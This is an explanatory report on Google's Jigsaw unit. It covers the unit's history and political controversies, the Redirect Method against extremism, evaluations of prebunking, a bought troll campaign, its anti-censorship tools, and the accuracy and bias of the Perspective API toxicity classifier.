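# Google Jigsaw: its work on online threats, toxic comments and AI-assisted public deliberation

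## What Jigsaw is and how its purpose changed

Jigsaw is a small unit of Google, based in New York, that builds free tools to address social and political problems. Google founded it in 2010 as Google Ideas. It has since worked on extremist recruitment, internet censorship, cyberattacks on news sites, abusive comments and, most recently, ways for thousands of people to take part in public decisions. Its better-known products include the Redirect Method, which uses advertisements to lead people who search for extremist material to videos that counter it, and Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026. On its website, Jigsaw calls itself "an incubator within Google that builds technologies to give people greater agency".

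Much of this work depends on two kinds of software, classifiers and large language models. Perspective API relies on classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to assign new items to a category or give them a score. The recent work on public opinion relies on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which can therefore write, summarise and answer questions.

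Google pays for all of Jigsaw's work, because Jigsaw gives its tools away and earns no revenue. Google's own money comes mainly from advertising, and the trade site CIO Dive noted in 2016 that this was how Google funded its side projects in general. Google benefits less directly in return. It can use some of the tools more widely. For example, Jigsaw developed Password Alert, which protects people against phishing, for Syrian activists, and Google later offered it to all its users. Another benefit is reputation. The news outlet Vice wrote that the press had seen Jigsaw as Google's "do-gooder enterprise", which offset less popular work such as helping the US military with artificial intelligence.

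### From the State Department to Google

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive in 2010, recruited Jared Cohen directly from the State Department to be the unit's first director. Cohen was 28 and had spent four years on the Policy Planning Staff, the department's internal strategy group, under Condoleezza Rice and then Hillary Clinton. Larson, in *Jared Cohen Featured in Foreign Policy*, recalled two episodes that had made Cohen well known. During the unrest over Iran's 2009 election, he asked Jack Dorsey of Twitter to postpone a maintenance shutdown so that the site would stay up. He also led delegations of technology executives for the State Department, including one that Schmidt joined.

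Cohen described the new unit as a "think/do tank" in an interview with *Foreign Policy*, which *Jared Cohen starts Google Ideas* (Weintraub, 2010) reprinted in part. The unit was modeled on Policy Planning and would gather people from government, business and elsewhere around one problem, then try to do something about it. These problems could range from counterterrorism and nonproliferation to development and "citizen empowerment". Asked what Google made possible that the State Department had not, Cohen named engineers, money and the freedom to hire talented young people. He added that on some topics "it's very sensitive for government to be the one doing this". That last reason invited a suspicion, which lasted for years, that Google Ideas was unofficially doing a government's work.

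At first, Google Ideas looked into human trafficking and cybercrime, and wanted to develop software for the first public opinion poll in Somalia. In 2013 it joined researchers at the universities of Texas and Chicago to launch Constitute, a searchable collection of national constitutions for people drafting new ones. Cohen's first hire was Yasmin Green, who had run sales strategy for Google in southern Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

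In February 2016 Schmidt announced that Google Ideas would become Jigsaw. He was then executive chairman of Alphabet, the holding company created in 2015 to own Google and its sister businesses. *Google's Plan To Fight 'Violent Extremism'* (Reisinger, 2016) described this as a change from think tank to incubator, which in practice meant building more products and convening experts less often. In his post, quoted by VentureBeat, Schmidt said the mission was "to use technology to tackle the toughest geopolitical challenges", and he gave violent extremism, online censorship and digital attacks as examples.

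Reporters disagreed about where the renamed unit stood in the company. VentureBeat called it a standalone incubator under Alphabet, while MediaPost's *Google Ideas Rebrands As Jigsaw* said it was moving under Alphabet but was not yet a separate business. Early in 2020 Alphabet quietly put Jigsaw back under Google's management, according to The Information's *Google Swallows Another Alphabet Unit* (2020). Jigsaw was the third Alphabet subsidiary to move under Google in two years, after the cybersecurity company Chronicle and the smart-home company Nest, so the move probably reflected Alphabet's general retreat from its structure of separate subsidiaries more than a judgment about Jigsaw itself.

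### The charge that it served US foreign policy

The overlap with American policy drew comment within weeks of Cohen's arrival. In the autumn of 2010, Cohen and Schmidt published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on technology and the power of states. *Google's Foreign Policy* (2010), a response from the think tank NDN, complained that they had advised the US government instead of addressing the interesting question of how an information company should conduct itself in world politics. Their arguments and many of their examples matched Clinton's January 2010 speech on internet freedom, which Cohen had helped to craft.

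Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, took this complaint further. His essay *Google Is Not What It Seems* (Assange, 2014), which *Newsweek* published from his book on Google, portrayed the company as an ally of the American state and Cohen as one of the people who connected the two. Assange called Cohen Google's "director of regime change" (quoted in Washington Examiner, 2016). Part of his case came from the internal emails of Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Texas. WikiLeaks began publishing the emails in February 2012, and the Beirut newspaper *Al Akhbar* searched them for material on Cohen.

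The Stratfor emails are weaker evidence than their tone suggests. Those about Cohen date from February 2011, during the Arab uprisings, and most of their striking claims come from Fred Burton, Stratfor's vice-president for counter-terrorism, who was passing on what "a very good Google source" had told him. SourceWatch's *Jared Cohen* reproduces long extracts from *Al Akhbar*'s account. In one message, Burton wrote that Google could not tell whether Cohen was acting for the State Department, for the White House or as "a hippie activist". According to another, Google was trying to stop Cohen from entering Gaza. But according to a further Stratfor message, quoted in Assange's essay, Google had "support and air cover" from both the White House and the State Department. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company running a covert operation with official backing would not normally need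 to ask whether its own employee had permission. Stratfor said that some of the published emails might be forged or altered and that some might be authentic, as St. Louis Jewish Light's *WikiLeaks release* reported.

The leak includes an internal Google email, quoted in the Algemeiner's *Wikileaks Global Intelligence Files, Israel Day 18*, in which Cohen explained a planned trip to the border between Azerbaijan and Iran. He said he wanted to meet Iranian communities and "to better understand the challenges faced by Iranians" for a Google Ideas group on repressive societies. The email describes research, though on a subject of obvious interest to the US government.

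An email of July 2012 from Clinton's State Department correspondence, which WikiLeaks drew attention to in March 2016, is much firmer evidence. Cohen told three officials, Bill Burns, Alec Ross and Jake Sullivan, that Google Ideas was about to launch a tool to map defections from the Syrian government. According to the Examiner, he explained that many people were tracking atrocities but nobody was mapping defections, which his team thought "important in encouraging more to defect and giving confidence to the opposition". Al Jazeera would take over the tool, verify the data and broadcast the results back into Syria. Cohen asked the officials to keep the plan to themselves and to raise anything the team should consider before the launch. Sullivan forwarded the message to Clinton as "a pretty cool idea". Clinton offered no opinion and asked for a printout of the attachments, according to Al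 Arabiya's *Google planned to help Syrian regime defectors leaked Clinton emails show* (2016).

Al Jazeera responded in *Our partnership with Google tracking Syria's defectors*, confirming that Google Ideas had approached it in July 2012 and that staff from both organizations had produced the interactive together. It defended the result as journalism and denied collaborating with Google or the State Department "in tracking Syria's defectors", apparently meaning that the reporting was its own. The Examiner's story included no comment from Google or Cohen.

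The 2012 email shows that the head of Google Ideas had a tool built in the hope of weakening a foreign government, told US officials about it in advance and invited their advice. It does not show that anyone in Washington requested, paid for or directed the work. Judging by the email, Google took the idea to the State Department. Assange's larger claim, that Google Ideas acted as an arm of the state, therefore rests on shared aims and on Cohen's contacts with former colleagues. If Google did act on its own initiative, that may be no more reassuring, because a company of its reach that takes sides in a civil war answers to even fewer people than a government department does.

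Jigsaw's government ties extended beyond the United States. Vice's *Google's Jigsaw Was Supposed to Save the Internet* (2019) revealed that the unit had hired Crown Prince Hussein of Jordan in January 2018 as a research analyst on cyberwar. Gissou Nia, a human rights lawyer who works on the Middle East, told Vice that employing the heir to a throne in an official post went further than the familiar practice of foreign governments buying influence at think tanks. Jigsaw declined to comment on the hire.

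### Complaints from staff and the cuts of 2023

The Vice investigation was mainly about the workplace, and the Jordanian appointment was a side matter. The reporter, Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai, spoke to more than a dozen anonymous current and former employees of a team that then numbered about 60. They described poor leadership, retaliation against people who complained and a chronic failure to keep staff, especially women engineers and researchers. About two dozen people had left since mid-2018.

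Franceschi-Bicchierai based some of the story on documents as well as testimony. After an internal morale survey produced strongly negative results, Jigsaw's leaders asked six employees to interview everyone on the team and write a report on the problems. He read that report and also obtained farewell emails. Lucas Dixon, Jigsaw's first engineer and later its chief scientist, left in April 2019 and warned colleagues about sliding into "a culture of 'positivity' where we rewrite our history to our benefit".

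A Jigsaw spokesperson denied any problem with retaliation and said the culture had improved over the previous two years. Cohen then wrote to the staff, in an email that Vice also published, "As CEO, I'm accountable for past failings". He said Jigsaw had carried out nearly all the recommendations of the internal review, which he dated to late 2017, and that scores on Google's staff survey had risen since. A former employee who had stayed in touch with the team disagreed and called the period after the review "business as usual".

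Some of the complaints concerned Jigsaw's products. Several employees believed that Cohen chose projects for the press coverage they would bring. Two insiders described a 2017 dispute with Citizen Lab, a digital rights group, over a joint website of security advice for activists. They said Cohen wanted Jigsaw's logo displayed prominently on the homepage and threatened to shut the project down without it. Outsiders cannot easily verify his motives, and unhappy former staff are not neutral witnesses. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, raised a question with Vice that is easier to test, though the answer differs by tool: "Has Jigsaw done any empirical research into the efficacy of their methods?"

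Cohen left for the bank Goldman Sachs in the summer of 2022, and Green became chief executive that July. Six months later Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts. In February 2023, Thomas Brewster and Richard Nieva reported in *Forbes*, citing former employees, that Jigsaw had lost between a third and a half of its team of 50, which would have left 25 to 33 people. Alphabet released no figure for Jigsaw and gave the departing staff no reason for the choice, though a unit without revenue is an obvious candidate for cuts.

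### From geopolitical threats to "structural agency"

The smaller Jigsaw has a different aim, which it set out in 2025 in *Building for Agency in the AI Era*. Jigsaw argues that many people feel cut off from the decisions and systems that affect their lives. It calls this a deficit in "structural agency", meaning that people want to shape their world more than they can, and it believes AI can help narrow the gap.

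Schmidt's 2016 mission was directed against extremist recruiters, censors and hackers. The new mission has no opponents and instead aims to reduce the distance between ordinary people and institutions, using software that lets an institution hear from far more people than a meeting or focus group could hold. The work has also moved from Syria and Iran to an online town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and a nationwide conversation for the 250th anniversary of American independence. Google Ideas tried to help people get around hostile states, but the newer projects need officials as partners, since a town hall achieves little unless somebody in office acts on the results.

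Jigsaw presents this as continuity. In its 2025 statement, it groups the older tools under the phrase "voice and choice" and says they have gotten tens of millions of people online and supported conversations on a thousand platforms. But the six areas of work listed on its website in July 2026 did not include disinformation or violent extremism, the first item on Schmidt's list. The two opinion-gathering projects came first, followed by access to blocked information, protection from cyberattacks, web encryption and online conversations.

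Green was still chief executive in mid-2026. Jigsaw's website gives no staff number, so the 2023 *Forbes* estimate is only a rough guide, and the team may have grown or shrunk since. In 2026 Jigsaw was working on the national conversation and the tools behind it, and winding down Perspective API.

The new aim is harder to assess than the old one, for which an observer can at least count blocked attacks or clicks on an advertisement. Structural agency, by Jigsaw's definition, concerns people's actual ability to shape their world, but the 2025 statement reports only how people in Bowling Green felt. Leaders were confident that they understood what residents wanted, and residents felt inspired. Both could be true even if none of the city's decisions changed.

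## Campaigns and tools against extremism, disinformation and censorship

The Redirect Method was Jigsaw's main project against violent extremism. It aimed to reach people who already sympathized with the jihadist group Islamic State (ISIS), using the same advertising tools that companies use to find customers. Jigsaw spent about a year developing it with outside partners, chiefly Moonshot CVE (later renamed Moonshot), a London startup that works against violent extremism.

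### How the Redirect Method works

The Redirect Method relies on Google's search advertising, which lets advertisers pay to show an ad to anyone who searches for a particular word or phrase. Green, then Jigsaw's head of research and development, explained the details at a public event in Washington. The Brookings Institution published the transcript as *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016).

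The work began with choosing search terms that would separate ISIS sympathizers from people who were only following the news. To find them, researchers studied ISIS propaganda, and Jigsaw interviewed former members and supporters. The list included slogans such as "enduring and expanding". It also included the names of ISIS media outlets, because former supporters had told Jigsaw that they distrusted the mainstream press. The Intercept (2016) put the total at 1,700 keywords.

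Moonshot then wrote ads in English, and a second partner, Quantum Communications, wrote them in Arabic. Some appeared as text above search results, others as images on websites or as short films before YouTube videos. Without sounding disapproving, the ads raised questions that the research had suggested these people were asking about ISIS's religious legitimacy, military strength and ability to govern.

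Clicking led to a YouTube playlist. The playlists drew on 116 videos by more than 83 creators, including citizen journalists, imams and ISIS defectors. Nearly all of the videos already existed, and some had not been made as a response to ISIS. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine*, Vidhya Ramalingam, a cofounder of Moonshot, said the videos had to be "authentic and credible".

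Ross Frenett, the other Moonshot founder at the Brookings event, said nobody in the target audience would click on an ad explaining why they should not join ISIS. The ads that did best looked as if they might lead to ISIS material. Some had click rates above 10%, while duller or more religious ones fell below 1%. One video was so ambiguous that a few viewers asked in the comments whether it was an ad for ISIS. Click rate is an awkward measure of success because the most popular ads best hid their purpose.

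Will McCants, who chaired the event, asked whether a company tied to Google should be challenging people's ideas. Green replied that the recruits she had met joined without knowing what awaited them, so the method simply gave people more information, using public videos and ads that anyone could buy. But when McCants asked whether an ISIS supporter could run a similar campaign, she said Google's rules banned terrorist ads. Google therefore decides who may use the technique on its own search engine. Few people will object to this in the case of ISIS, but the choice is more contentious for ultranationalism, misinformation and irregular migration, which Moonshot has since listed among the method's targets.

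### What clicks and viewing times can establish

The pilot ran for eight weeks between January and March 2016. Green reported that it reached 320,000 people, who watched more than half a million minutes of video. New Tactics' *The Redirect Method*, from a project that collects methods for human rights campaigners, counts nearly 58,000 English users and 263,000 Arabic users. According to New Tactics, people clicked on the ads three to four times as often as on an average ad, then watched for twice as long as the average YouTube viewer. The reported total works out to about a minute and a half of video per person, or more for those who clicked if the 320,000 includes people who only saw an ad.

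None of these numbers shows that anyone changed their mind. People may click on an ad because it looks like propaganda, then leave when they find that it isn't. Frenett was encouraged that people who gave the videos a thumbs-down often kept watching, but they may have been watching to scoff. Even if some viewers later lost interest in ISIS, people who never saw an ad may have done so too, so measuring the campaign's effect would require a comparison group. Green acknowledged that Jigsaw could not measure how many people had given up plans to travel to ISIS territory because of the campaign.

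Frenett thought a better test was possible in a second phase, in North America, which he said would use randomized trials, as other fields do, to compare how much extremist content people consumed with and without the ads. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, evaluated the North American campaign in 2018, but without such a trial. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?*, Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of RAND found that 3.2% of people clicked on the ads against jihadism, matching the average for advertising campaigns, and 2.2% clicked on those against the far right. Viewers stayed for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist.

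RAND found that the ads reached people searching for extremist material and that these people clicked about as often as ordinary consumers do, but it could not establish any effect on their beliefs or behavior. Helmus and Klein suggested adding a phone number or a link to a counselor, which would provide a stronger measure of response than clicks, and checking whether people's online comments changed after they saw the videos.

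From May to November 2019, Moonshot and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism and extremism, ran the method in every US county. They chose 17,134 search terms related to white supremacism and 85,327 related to Islamist extremism. They tried to exclude people who were only curious, according to the Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism*. A search for "The Turner Diaries", a white supremacist novel, did not trigger an ad, but adding "PDF" did, because it suggested the person wanted to read the book.

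The ads against white supremacism drew just over 4,000 clicks and 5,509 minutes of viewing, and those against Islamist extremism drew just over 500 clicks and 534 minutes. That is about a minute of viewing per click, and between one and two clicks per county in half a year. Google showed the ads more than 200,000 times, and people clicked a little over 2% of the time. The organizers called this rate high, although it was below the average RAND had used for comparison. They acknowledged that they did not know how the videos had affected viewers.

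They found the results after the mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, that August the most promising. Viewing of one playlist, which challenged the idea of fighting for "white heritage", rose by 224%. But across the campaign against white supremacism, ads appeared 104% more often while clicks rose by only 59%. If the two figures cover the same period, the share of ads clicked fell by about a fifth. The shooting brought many more people to these search terms, and the newcomers were less interested in the alternative.

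By 2022 Moonshot had used the method in more than 39 countries and 24 languages, according to *The Redirect Method (TRM)* (2023), its entry in a European Union collection of prevention work by the Radicalisation Awareness Network. Moonshot evaluates each campaign itself, using figures such as clicks, viewing time and pages visited. YouTube also built features from the method into its own site. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, was unconvinced. In April 2018 it reviewed 710 YouTube videos found by searching for terms linked to Islamic extremism, and only 15 might count as opposing it. This suggests that searches on YouTube itself seldom led to such videos, though it is little evidence about the people who clicked on an ad.

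In *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) looked for every published evaluation of a real campaign of this type. They found 30 reports on 25 campaigns, too varied in method to combine statistically, and concluded that evidence of effectiveness remained limited. After a decade of use, the Redirect Method is a proven way of finding an audience that is otherwise hard to reach, but it is still unknown whether the method does that audience any good.

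### Prebunking and its experiments

Prebunking is meant for everyone and starts earlier than the Redirect Method, which deals with people who are already looking for extremist material. It teaches people to recognize a manipulation technique before they encounter it. The approach is based on inoculation theory, the idea that a small, weakened dose of a misleading argument can prepare the mind much as a vaccine prepares the body. A prebunking video warns viewers that somebody may try to manipulate them, explains why the technique is misleading, and shows a harmless example. A video on incoherent arguments used a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

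Because a prebunking lesson is about a technique, nobody has to decide which political claims are true. Prebunking is also much easier to test, since researchers can show one group the video and another group something else, then compare their answers. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran this kind of test on five videos made with Jigsaw. Beth Goldberg, one of the paper's five authors, worked at Jigsaw. The videos covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, false dichotomies (presenting two options as if no others existed), scapegoating and personal attacks.

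Six of the studies were controlled experiments with 6,464 Americans recruited online. Each person watched either a 90-second prebunking video or a video about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post appeared at random in a manipulative or a neutral version. The researchers mainly measured what they called discernment, the difference between a person's ratings of the two kinds of post. If a video merely made people suspicious of everything, they would rate both kinds as more manipulative, and the difference would not grow.

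People who watched the videos became better at recognizing the techniques, with effects ranging from 0.28 to 0.68 in Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. At 0.68, the average person who saw the video would outscore about three-quarters of those who did not. The effects on what people said they would share were smaller, between 0.10 and 0.34, and were not statistically significant for the incoherence and scapegoating videos.

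In the seventh study, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos as YouTube ads for American adults who had recently watched political or news content. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, a random 30% of these viewers received one question asking them to name the technique in a headline. The researchers put the same questions to similar users who had not seen the videos. A total of 22,632 people answered, and those who had seen a video answered a median of 18.4 hours after watching it.

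The videos raised the share of correct answers by about 5% on average. In the statistic the team used for comparing two proportions, Cohen's *h*, the effect was 0.09:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the share of correct answers among people who saw a video and *p*₂ the share among those who did not. Where about half of people answer correctly, an *h* of 0.09 means a gap of roughly 4.5 percentage points. That is just under 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The false dichotomies video had an effect of 0.13, and the emotional language video 0.05. Still, each view cost about five cents, so if five more viewers in every hundred could name the technique, each additional correct viewer cost about a dollar.

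The YouTube test also had a weaker design than the earlier experiments. Viewers could skip the ad, so those who watched for 30 seconds may have been more attentive than the comparison group. Every headline in the test was manipulative, so people could score better by becoming more suspicious, or by remembering the term "false dichotomy" from the day before, without getting better at telling good arguments from bad.

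### From the experiments to European elections

Jigsaw was already preparing a prebunking campaign when the study appeared. That day, DW's *Google to combat misinfo on Ukrainian refugees* (2022) reported that the campaign would start within a week in Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. According to Google's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe*, its six videos addressed the claims that Ukrainian refugees were to blame for the rising cost of living and that they were violent. The experiments, by contrast, had used humorous examples with no political content so that viewers would not become defensive.

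Later campaigns went back to general techniques. The largest came before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, when Jigsaw, Google and Moonshot ran three short animated videos in France, Germany, Italy, Belgium and Poland. The ads targeted people aged 45 and over and reached more than 120 million people on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* compared viewers with people who had not seen the videos, using one-question surveys of 304,565 people. Viewers were on average 1.53% better at detecting manipulation. One of the three videos had no effect in Germany, and two had none in Poland.

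Moonshot estimated from the average gain and the size of the audience that more than 1.5 million people had improved their skills, though nobody tested most of them. A prebunking campaign on this scale can help many people even if it makes no difference to the great majority of its viewers.

Results have varied widely between countries. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine* reports average gains of 5.4% in Germany in 2023, 1.8% in Indonesia the same year and 8.7% in Ukraine in 2024. The best Ukrainian video, with a gain of 17.8%, was about astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support. Moonshot attributes this result to the video giving Ukrainians a name for a practice they already knew well. That is plausible, but some of the gain may then have been new vocabulary, since the surveys tested whether people could recall a technique and match it to a headline.

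The two main doubts about prebunking are that it may make people distrust everything and that its effects may soon fade. There is better evidence on the first. In September 2024, Moonshot surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 45 and over in 12 EU countries, this time using both manipulative and ordinary content. People who had watched a video became better at telling the two apart. In most cases they were also more willing to share ordinary content, whereas general suspicion would have made them less willing. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) has since reported survey research on the same three videos with 19,735 people. Publication in a journal opens the work to outside scrutiny, but the study is not an independent test, because Goldberg again co-wrote it.

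Moonshot also pointed out that the survey closely matched the YouTube results, with a gain of 1.61% against 1.53%. It calculated the survey figure by dividing the measured effects by six, because earlier studies had found effects about six times as large in surveys as in real life. The adjustment is reasonable, but the close match depends a good deal on the choice of divisor.

These campaigns provide very little evidence on whether the effect lasts or changes what people watch and share. The 2022 experiments tested people immediately after the video or within a day, and the European surveys on YouTube tested them within 48 hours. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say how long the effect lasted, and they had no data on what people on YouTube went on to watch or share. An effect that lasts a few days would be much less useful in a five-week election campaign than one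 that lasts until the vote.

### The disinformation campaign that Jigsaw bought

In early 2018, Jigsaw tested how easily a private customer could buy disinformation. Jigsaw and a security firm searched Russian-language black-market forums and found a seller called SEOTweet, which offered a two-week campaign for $250. Jigsaw built a target website called "Down With Stalin", about the long-running Russian argument over whether Stalin was a hero or a criminal, and paid SEOTweet to attack it. *Wired* first reported the experiment in June 2019.

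SEOTweet posted 730 tweets from 25 accounts, along with 100 comments on forums and blogs. Some of these appeared on sites about cars or crafts, according to The Next Web's *This Google sister company showed you can buy a troll campaign* (2019). Many seemed to be written by people. The seller also offered to use false complaints to get the site taken down for $500, which Jigsaw declined. Axios' *Google sibling company Jigsaw purchased a Russian troll campaign* (2019) reported that SEOTweet assumed its customer cared about Russian politics and, without any instruction, wrote many of the tweets in support of Vladimir Putin.

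Axios objected that an American company had interfered in Russia's affairs, something the United States condemns. Engadget (2019) reported complaints that Jigsaw had paid a troll and caused people to read praise of a genocidal dictator. Some critics also doubted that anyone still needed proof that trolling services existed. Dan Keyserling, Jigsaw's chief of staff, answered that the unit had weighed "the relatively minor impact" of a small campaign against the need to expose "the world of digital mercenaries".

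Keyserling's defense depends on the exposure, which Jigsaw handled badly. It had not published its findings, and Twitter had suspended the 25 accounts, so outside researchers had little to examine. MediaPost's *Alphabet-Owned Jigsaw Experimented With Russian Troll Campaign* quotes Alina Polyakova of the Brookings Institution, who objected to Jigsaw "not actually publicizing it" but not to the experiment itself. The experiment showed that a few hundred dollars could buy a coordinated attack on a website, but not that the attack persuaded anyone. As with the Redirect Method, a count of posts could not establish that.

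### Project Shield and Outline

Project Shield protects websites against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with so many requests that ordinary visitors cannot get through. Visitors to a protected site first connect to Google's servers, which filter out attack traffic and pass on the rest. Google offers the service free to news organizations, human rights groups and others whom such attacks could silence.

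Outline helps people get around internet censorship. A person or group outside the censored network, such as a news organization, uses Jigsaw's software to set up a private server and gives access to people it trusts. The software encrypts their traffic to the server, which forwards it to the open internet, so the censor cannot easily see which sites they visit. Many small private servers are also harder to find and block than one large commercial service. In July 2026, Jigsaw still listed both protection from attacks and access to blocked information as part of its work.

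## Perspective API: how it scored comments, where it erred and why its closure matters

Perspective API deals with rude and abusive comments that drive other people out of online discussions. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service for publishers and platforms that receive more comments than their moderators can read. A website sends the text of a comment to Jigsaw's servers and gets back a set of scores. In June 2017, *The New York Times* announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments. By 2021, Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to the trade site OODA Loop.

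### From Wikipedia comments to a score

The first models grew out of a joint project with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon collected 63 million comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages and paid crowd workers to label about 116,000 of them. At least ten workers judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Only about 1% of a random sample contained either, too few to train a classifier, so the researchers added comments that users had made around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. About 17% of these were attacks.

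The labelers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the classifier on the share of labelers who saw an attack, so if seven out of ten did, the comment was labeled 0.7 instead of "yes". The classifier used short sequences of characters to predict this share for comments that nobody had labeled. It predicted the judgment of ten people slightly better than the pooled opinion of three others did.

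Perspective's main score is for toxicity, which is broader than personal attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave the discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the tool's use in research, points out that labelers could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude or if it seemed likely to make people leave, whereas the definition requires both.

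The review also questions whether toxic comments drive people away. In one experiment it cites, people spent less time on their social media feeds when toxic posts were removed. But scrolling through a feed is different from taking part in a discussion, and an insult may drive away its target even if it entertains other readers.

Besides toxicity, Perspective returns scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack, meaning hostility toward people because of who they are. At first, Jigsaw trained a separate model for each language. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the single multilingual model that Jigsaw introduced in December 2021 for ten new languages. Many language models divide text into words and word fragments from a fixed list, which works badly when somebody types "@" for "a" to get past a filter. The new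 model instead takes in text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, and learns how to group them.

Jigsaw first trained this model to fill in missing passages in web pages and in a collection of 4.6 billion messages and comments. It then trained the model on 38 million labeled examples, which were heavily skewed toward English. Jigsaw measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.977 for English, 0.947 for Dutch, 0.896 for Japanese and 0.819 for Indonesian.

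In every language, Perspective scores only the text, without information about who wrote a comment, whom it addresses or what came before, so a joke between friends scores the same as identical words sent to a stranger. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation.

### What a score means and how a threshold works

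Scores run from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw's researchers describe them as probabilities that a comment is toxic. In the Wikipedia study, a score of 0.7 meant that about seven people in ten would call the comment an attack. On this reading, the score does not measure severity, so a mild remark that every reader recognizes as rude can score higher than a vicious one that half of readers miss.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's scores have no such clear meaning, because a score doesn't match how common toxic comments are, how severe a comment is or how many people would agree about it. They rely on technical documentation from 2017, in which Jigsaw described adjusting the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, a balance few real comment sections have. Such an adjustment need not change which of two comments scores higher, so it may do little harm to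 a moderator who reviews the highest-scoring comments first. But it misleads anyone who reads a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that a comment is toxic.

Many users need a yes or no, so they choose a threshold, the score above which they treat a text as toxic. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers usually set it between 0.5 and 0.7. How well a threshold works depends on the comments as well as the classifier. The table shows the results for two invented sets of 10,000 comments, assuming a threshold that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

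| | Half of comments are toxic | 2% of comments are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5,000 | 200 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 4,000 | 160 |
| Other comments flagged | 250 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 25% |

The classifier is equally good in both cases, but in the second, harmless comments are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber all the toxic ones. A website that tests a threshold on a balanced sample may therefore flag more harmless comments in practice than it expected.

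The Wikipedia study shows the same problem with real figures. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, at which their classifier produced as many false alarms as missed attacks. It wrongly flagged only about one harmless comment in 300, but 37% of its flags were wrong because attacks were so rare.

How much harm a wrong flag does depends on how the site uses it. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a Perspective plug-in that let administrators set separate thresholds for warning people before they posted and for sending a post to a moderator. Both are milder than automatic deletion. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that an error can even help the people it affects, because a harmless comment with a high score may appear sooner than the rest if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first.

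### Harmless comments with high scores

Jigsaw's own researchers documented Perspective's best-known kind of error in research classifiers, not in the live service. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the cause to the training data, in which "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall because people often used it as an insult.

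A comment containing the word was therefore six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. About one comment in ten was toxic, so more than half of the comments with the word were toxic. With few harmless examples to learn from, a classifier could reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

As a remedy, the team added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words to the training data, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each word down to the average. They then tested the classifiers on 77,000 invented sentences that put different identity words into the same templates, from "I am a ... person, ask me anything" to plain abuse. Differences in the false alarm rate between words shrank by about 29%, and accuracy on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the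 improvement came from the choice of examples, but this method only works for words listed in advance.

Invented sentences are also a limited test. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) followed up in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* with a large set of real comments and measures of bias that do not depend on a threshold. Some of the bias persisted. Lees and colleagues tested a smaller version of the multilingual model in 12 languages and found that, in Korean and Japanese, harmless sentences containing words for "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences without those words at least half the time.

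Most of the evidence on African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, also comes from other classifiers. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues trained a classifier on each of two collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers. One classifier wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. In a separate collection, both classifiers marked tweets in the dialect as offensive or abusive about twice as often as other tweets.

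Sap and colleagues tested Perspective separately in December 2018, so the twofold difference does not apply to it. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" 0.06, although speakers of the dialect understand the first as harmless. The researchers also measured the correlation between Perspective's scores and the likelihood that a tweet was in the dialect. It was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labeled collections, but only 0.06 in random tweets and 0.04 in tweets by people who had reported their race.

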